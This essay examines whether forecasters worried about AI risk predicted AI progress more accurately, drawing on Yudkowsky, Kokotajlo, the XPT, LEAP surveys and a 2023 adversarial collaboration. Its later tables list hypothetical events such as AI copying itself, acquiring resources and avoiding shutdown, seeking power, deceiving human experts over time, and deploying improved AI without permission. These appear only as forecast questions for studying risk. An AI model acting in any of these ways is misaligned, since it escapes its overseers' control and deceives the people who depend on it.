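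Hinton made his mistaken prediction about radiology in 2016, but he did not publicly raise the alarm about losing control of AI until 2023, when he left Google. Until shortly before then, he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. In 2016 he therefore expected progress too soon in one application of AI and, by his own later judgement, too late in AI overall. Critics often cite the radiology prediction as a failure by a prominent worrier. An analyst who sorted forecasters by their concern today, rather than when they made their predictions, would also count it against the worried.

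*On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists several of Yudkowsky's early predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Both predictions failed. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small group using a few insights and modest computing power to build a world-changing AI, "a brain in a box in a basement". Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

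In 1999 Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology and hoped that superintelligence would arrive first and control it. He became deeply concerned about AI itself later. Garfinkel still considers the parallel informative, because in both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than others that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and conceded that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He defended using old cases by arguing that, among forecasts about distant technology, only the old ones have clearly proved right or wrong. He also noted that Hanson, Yudkowsky's less worried opponent, had praised Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand that now looks like a dead end.

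The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the main reply, arguing that people with cleaner records have mostly made no large claims, and that for anyone opening up a new subject "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Garfinkel answered that an original thinker can deserve a careful hearing even if his probabilities deserve no special trust. Garfinkel has the stronger argument on accuracy. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and wanted people to correct for that while still giving Yudkowsky's general outlook considerable weight.

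Garfinkel later admitted that he had not properly supported his central claim that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other people who have studied the subject. He said he might drop an example about the logic of rational choice. But he defended the nanotechnology example against readers who compared it to a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky had helped found an organisation based on that belief. He also observed that excessive confidence can lead someone to a view early, so being first is not in itself a sign of reliability. The Olympiad result three years later added one modest success to Yudkowsky's record.

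### Selection and hindsight

Matthews's essay and Garfinkel's post draw on overlapping groups of people but give opposite impressions, largely because Matthews collected successes while Garfinkel collected failures. Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he met in 2015 but recalls talking to Olah, Askell and Shlegeris. He might well have forgotten them if their careers had come to nothing. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier circle of technological optimists, as a case where similar speculation about the future went badly wrong.

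Chance alone will produce some impressive records. If 1,000 commentators each made five predictions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them would get all five right, and those 31 would attract the most attention. Kokotajlo's scenario is far too detailed to be a series of random guesses. Still, he is famous partly because it came true, and nobody has collected the scenarios that other people wrote in 2021. He recognized this problem and challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed scenario of their own from that year.

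People who score predictions after the fact also choose which sentences count as predictions and how loosely to read them. Kokotajlo's chapter on 2024 says that China and the United States are "in a full-on chip battle now, with export controls and tariffs". The United States had already restricted chip exports in late 2022. Collier credits him with foreseeing the conflict when few people did, and treats the date as a detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that "he got it all right" but lists this item first among the exceptions, because the date was wrong. A third scorer could note that the sentence was literally true in 2024.

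All three judgements are fair, but together such choices have a large effect on a forecaster's score. The 2025 grading gives Kokotajlo 54% if partly right claims earn nothing and 80% if they earn full credit. That difference is large enough to reverse most comparisons with a forecaster graded by someone else. Many of the scorers also know each other. For example, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*.

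Vague predictions may never be shown to be wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI propaganda might be exactly as widespread as he had predicted without anyone realising it. More carefully worded predictions can also be hard to judge. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed predictions she had made that January. She had decided that one of them, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had plainly failed, but then found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed. Cotra is a worried forecaster with a good record, but by early March her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked too low.

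The named cases show that a person can be gravely worried about AI and forecast it well. Kokotajlo's technical predictions are enough to refute the idea that only people who misunderstand the technology fear it. But the cases can't establish a correlation between worry and accuracy, because that also depends on the worried people who forecast badly and the unworried people who forecast well, and most people in both groups are obscure. If 200 public commentators were worried and 800 were not, and 5% of each group forecast very well, a writer could fill an accurate essay with ten worried people who had been right, even though worried commentators were no more likely to forecast well than unworried ones.

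A better test would start from everyone who made a dated prediction in a given period, before the outcomes were known. *2025 in AI predictions* collects such statements from many people, but few of them can be scored. The journalist Kevin Roose expected one or more companies to claim that they had created artificial general intelligence, "probably in 2026 or 2027", which anyone can check against company announcements. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads a group that campaigns on AI risk, said that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines, but no event at the end of that period would show whether he was right.

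## Whether accuracy about AI progress makes a risk estimate more credible

Trusting people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe because they predicted AI progress well requires several assumptions. Many readers would do this if a future study found that people who worry about AI are clearly better than others at predicting its progress.

1. People who worry more about AI risk have predicted AI progress more accurately.
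2. They did so because they understood AI, and not only because they tend to expect fast progress.
3. The same understanding helps them judge whether highly capable AI will be dangerous.
4. No equally accurate group gives much lower estimates of the danger.
5. The worried group's risk estimates therefore deserve more weight than other people's.

### Assessing the argument

The best evidence that people more concerned about AI risk predict AI progress more accurately comes from the XPT, where AI experts were more worried than superforecasters and gave higher probabilities to the benchmark results that followed. Among individuals, however, the organisers found almost no correlation between concern and accuracy. The accuracy scores covered other subjects as well as AI, which could have hidden a real link, but this possibility isn't evidence that the link exists.

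Even if people worried about AI risk did predict progress more accurately, they may just have expected fast progress in years when AI beat expectations. A forecast that gets the causes right is better evidence of understanding. In 2021, for instance, Kokotajlo described developers letting models run longer before they answered, and someone who only expected fast progress would have had no reason to predict that. But he is one person, and nobody has shown that understanding explains the success of worried forecasters as a group.

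It is even harder to show that understanding AI progress helps people judge its dangers. But people who follow how companies train AI systems probably know something about how those systems misbehave, since the same training shapes both their abilities and their faults. Some people also estimate the risk as low partly because they believe the world changes slowly. If AI advances keep coming sooner than they expect, they lose that reason for confidence.

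Predicting a catastrophe requires judging what goals AI systems will develop, whether people could stop them, and how governments will respond, whereas predicting a benchmark score mostly requires knowledge of recent results and company plans. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A good record of predicting benchmark scores supports a person's factual beliefs and perhaps some causal ones, but it isn't evidence for their definitions or moral views.

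Skill at predicting AI progress may also carry over only weakly to judging danger. Suppose the correlation between the two skills is 0.2. Someone two standard deviations above average at predicting progress, at about the 98th percentile, would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average at judging danger, at about the 66th percentile. With a correlation of 0.6, they would be expected to be at about the 88th. Nobody has measured this correlation, because long-range risk estimates cannot yet be scored.

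Some accurate forecasters are less worried. In the AI Digest survey, people with longer timelines predicted benchmarks as well as people with shorter ones, and Kurzweil expected rapid progress for decades without much fear of it. Defenders of the argument can answer that few unworried people have published detailed forecasts of fast progress that came true, though few worried people have either.

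How much the conclusion matters depends on how an observer combines conflicting estimates. Suppose one group puts the risk at 20% and another at 0.12%. A simple average is about 10%, and doubling the worried group's weight raises it to 13%. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives 1.7% with equal weights and 4% with the double weight. In this example, the choice of method changes the result more than doubling the worried group's weight does.

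### What fast progress implies about risk

Fast progress can be a reason to worry, no matter who predicted it. An example with invented numbers shows how strong a reason it can be. An observer assigns each of three views of AI a prior probability, which is its probability before the new evidence. The observer then estimates how likely the actual progress would have been if each view were true.

| View | Prior probability | Chance of the observed progress | Updated probability |
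|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast and AI is dangerous | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Progress is fast and AI is safe | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Progress is slow and AI is safe | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Multiplying the first two columns of numbers gives 0.06, 0.18 and 0.09, which add up to 0.33. Dividing each product by 0.33 gives the updated probabilities. The risk has risen from 10% to 18%, so the observer should be more worried. But "fast and safe" is still three times as probable as "fast and dangerous", because the progress was equally probable under both views. Even if the observer became certain that progress was fast, the risk would be only 25%.

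Someone who became more worried about AI risk because AI advanced quickly didn't need to know who had predicted that progress. Learning that a worried person predicted it should not make them more worried again, unless that person's record is also evidence about the danger itself.

The two fast views might make different predictions, however. People who expect AI to be dangerous often expect it to improve very suddenly, for example by improving itself. If the observed progress had a probability of 0.8 under the dangerous view, the risk would have risen to 23%, and the odds between the two fast views would have moved from 3:1 to 2.25:1. Benchmark results are therefore evidence about danger only where the two views predict different results.

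Experts think that faster progress would be more dangerous. In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists for the probability, under two scenarios, that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

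| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

General pessimism doesn't explain this difference, because the median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one. These figures are still opinions about the link between speed and danger, and panellists who saw both scenarios together may have felt they should give different answers.

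Suppose someone accepts both median estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and thinks these are the only two possibilities. If new benchmark results raise their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, their overall estimate of catastrophe rises from 3.6% to 6%. Evidence about speed alone could not raise it above 10%.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Someone's record of predicting benchmark results is little evidence of whether they are right about that.

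### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In its 2023 adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for near-term events that would change people's minds about long-term risk (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The organisers chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, nine of them superforecasters. They also chose 11 worried participants, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

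The sceptics and the worried group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks of reading, debate and video calls, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

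The groups understood each other's arguments but still disagreed, which is not unusual for such exercises. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, while 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated.

Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for informative questions, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was by 2030 and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened. The question that best narrowed the gap was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

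Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with two participants, whom they call Yael and Blake.

| | Yael (worried) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe in 2023 | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, so answering the best question would narrow the gap by about one point on average. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the new gap at 21.48. Most of the narrowing would come from Yael becoming less concerned if evaluators found nothing.

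The result is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that near-term events don't matter. The one-point figure measures how much participants expected to converge, and a real surprise could change their estimates much more. People who give a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will later exceed 1%. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators had found the dangerous abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance.

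The two groups differed less in their forecasts of AI capabilities. On a question about AI's ability to write code, the worried group gave 65% and the sceptics 70%. On whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems, the worried group gave 10% and the sceptics 20%. They did differ on some capabilities, such as robots that could assemble a complicated model car, to which the worried group gave 20% and the sceptics 5%. Neither group's median member would have changed their risk estimate on learning that AI could write published academic reviews and popular apps by itself.

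Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. Some sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, or that society might not use the most powerful systems widely.

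The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very poor. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found its focus on extinction misleading because he thought other extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely. That is a fair criticism of the headline numbers, but it doesn't explain most of the gap between the groups' estimates for 2100. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by then, the worried group still gave 32% and the sceptics 1%.

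### Whose forecasting record is relevant

People who favour low risk estimates can make a parallel argument about superforecasters. Superforecasters have excellent records on many subjects, over too long a period to be explained by luck. Good judgement about uncertain events should also help with AI, and few people with comparable records are much more worried. On this view, superforecasters' low estimates deserve more weight.

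Superforecasters' broad experience seems relevant, because human extinction would depend on politics, weapons and economics as well as on AI. But the average question in one large tournament that Rosenberg and colleagues cite was open for only 214 days, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in 2022 by more than experts did. Anyone who thinks that a good record of predicting elections carries over to predicting extinction but a good record on AI benchmarks doesn't, or the reverse, needs to explain the difference.

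Readers of the 2023 study argued about this soon after its publication. One superforecaster, who had taken part in the XPT but not in the collaboration, thought the sceptics' refusal to change their minds was a bad sign for the case for AI risk. He argued that if careful people with good records spend many hours on a long chain of reasoning and remain unpersuaded, others should not put much trust in it. A critic replied that those records were for geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several worried participants had equalled or beaten them. Rosenberg and colleagues confirm that several worried participants had strong public records on short-range questions.

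Another objection was that the organisers had chosen the sceptics for their low estimates, so it was unsurprising that they remained sceptical. The superforecaster answered that the XPT had not selected people that way and that its superforecasters had barely changed their estimates either. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics added that the group could have started low and then risen by a few points as they found flaws in their early thinking.

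The stability of the sceptics' estimates is therefore some evidence against the arguments they heard, though the sceptics may also have been unusually hard to persuade. If two groups with equally good forecasting records gave median estimates of 20% and 0.12%, neither group's general record is enough to show that its estimate is right.

Participants' own answers suggest that they already trusted people who shared their views. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI would reach 5% by 2030. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers would not have changed their own estimates if the researchers halved theirs.

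### Long horizons, rare events and human responses

Most research on forecasting skill covers predictions up to two years ahead, but the risk estimates extend to 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues cite work by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than in forecasts of two years or less. This suggests that experts can have some skill at predicting decades ahead, but it doesn't show that they have any at 75 years or for a technology without close precedents.

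Forecasters get little feedback on predictions of rare events, even over short periods. If the worried group's 20% risk of catastrophe were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of no catastrophe in the first three years would be about 99%. The sceptics put that chance at nearly 100%, so three years without a catastrophe favour them by odds of only about 1.01 to 1. A catastrophe would count against the sceptics, but there might be nobody left to score the forecasts.

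Risk estimates are also hard to judge because a warning can change the outcome. If worried people persuade governments to adopt effective safety rules and no catastrophe follows, they will look like poor forecasters. People who weren't worried may have correctly expected those rules, or they may have underestimated a danger that the rules removed. Forecasts of AI progress have less of this problem, since predicting a high benchmark score does little to prevent one.

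In their 2022 proposal for better forecasting tournaments, Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters for two estimates, one assuming that a government adopts a policy immediately and one assuming that it doesn't. The difference shows how much the forecaster thinks the policy would help, regardless of how likely the government is to adopt it. But nobody can check both estimates, because only one of the two assumptions will turn out to be true.

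### Tetlock's proposal for linking short and long forecasts

In their 2022 proposal, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also describe a way to connect questions that resolve soon with outcomes that may be decades away. Organisers would collect early-warning indicators for a long-run outcome. Each indicator should be strongly related to the outcome but not to the other indicators, so that it provides separate information. Forecasters who predicted the indicators well would then deserve more attention when they forecast the outcome.

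A more demanding version arranges the questions in a "conditional tree". In an invented example, forecasters first estimate whether AI will be strong at software engineering by 2030. They then give a 45% chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 if it is, and 10% if it isn't. Finally, they estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 on each branch. Organisers can rate a question A by how much its answer would change forecasts of a later event X:

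evidence ratio = |average P(X if A) − average P(X if not A)| / spread within branches

The spread is the average standard deviation of forecasters' answers within the two branches, plus a small constant. If forecasters average 20% on one branch and 8% on the other, with a spread of 6 points, the ratio is 12 divided by 6, or 2. A question about which team will win a baseball championship would score close to zero. The ratio is high for questions that forecasters think are important and whose implications they agree on.

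Comparing two groups' average risk estimates cannot show that either group is right, because both averages are opinions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how quickly the link between short-run and long-run accuracy weakens, and their chart of accuracy falling over time is a projection rather than a plot of data. Tournament organisers could measure this weakening over one, three and eight years, which would make guesses about later decades better informed.

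The 2023 collaboration showed how uncertain the links are between AI progress and risk. Its participants forecast whether world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070. The worried group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%, so growth that fast would strongly favour the worried group's forecast, but it would not settle whether the group's warnings were right. Across both groups, ten people said that such growth would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought the growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of more dangerous systems to come.

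### Forecasts of danger as a closer test

A more relevant test would score forecasts about deception, misuse, accidents and safety measures. In the invented example with three views, suppose researchers look for serious deception by AI systems. The chance that they will find it is 50% under the dangerous view and 20% under each of the two safe views. If they find it, the probability of the dangerous view rises from 18% to 36%. If they don't, it falls to 12%. Unlike the benchmark results, this evidence changes the odds between "fast and dangerous" and "fast and safe".

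The collaboration's participants made several forecasts of this kind for 2030. The last two columns show how much each result should change the views of an observer who initially trusted the two groups equally.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 for the worried | 1.3 to 1 for the sceptics |
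| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 for the worried | 1.4 to 1 for the sceptics |
| A leading model shows that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 15% | 5% | 3 to 1 for the worried | 1.1 to 1 for the sceptics |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without permission | 10% | 2% | 5 to 1 for the worried | 1.1 to 1 for the sceptics |
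| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 0.25% | 20 to 1 for the worried | 1.05 to 1 for the sceptics |

One clear demonstration of danger would therefore be stronger evidence than several years without one. If the five events were independent and none of them happened, the combined odds would favour the sceptics by only about 2.3 to 1. The events are probably related, which would make even that figure too high.

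These forecasts also varied widely with how long participants spent on them. The worried group's median for the question about avoiding shutdown was 40% when participants spent about ten minutes on it and 25% when they spent about an hour. The difference was larger for the question about deadly events. The group's median risk of existential catastrophe if such events happened was 37% after about ten minutes and 17% after about an hour, which was below the group's starting estimate. Some participants may have reasoned that early disasters would provoke a strong response.

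Two forecasters with the same view of AI could also give very different probabilities if they interpret a question differently. For example, a reader of the institute's summary asked what it meant for an AI system to avoid being shut down. The system might only need to rent space from several cloud companies and restart a copy whenever someone deleted one, or it might have to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

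The two groups can also disagree sharply on a question that has little bearing on danger. The worried participants gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the sceptics gave 10%. Either result would strongly favour one group's forecasting, yet the median member of each group said that the answer would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

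Experts and superforecasters barely differ on some other questions about danger. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. That implies a probability of about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters that one will happen by 2031, so the result will hardly favour either group. The low estimates of extinction risk that superforecasters gave in 2022 are evidently compatible with expecting serious accidents and attacks.

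Some forecasts about AI's dangers and the response to them can already be checked, and worried people weren't clearly more accurate. The AI Digest respondents, who were mostly worried about AI, apparently underestimated one of OpenAI's risk ratings and overestimated public concern about technology. Kokotajlo was wrong about AI propaganda and censorship. None of these examples compares worried forecasters with unworried ones on the same question.

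Forecasts of safety measures can be just as hard to settle. LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models, so someone who had predicted firm government action within weeks would have received no credit despite being broadly right.

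LEAP could still provide a better comparison if analysts chose panellists who expect a similar pace of AI progress but disagree about its dangers, and scored their forecasts of harm. One measure is the losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figure for 2026 will be available long before 2030, but analysts will not know which of the two forecasts to score until 2030, when they can judge how fast AI has progressed.
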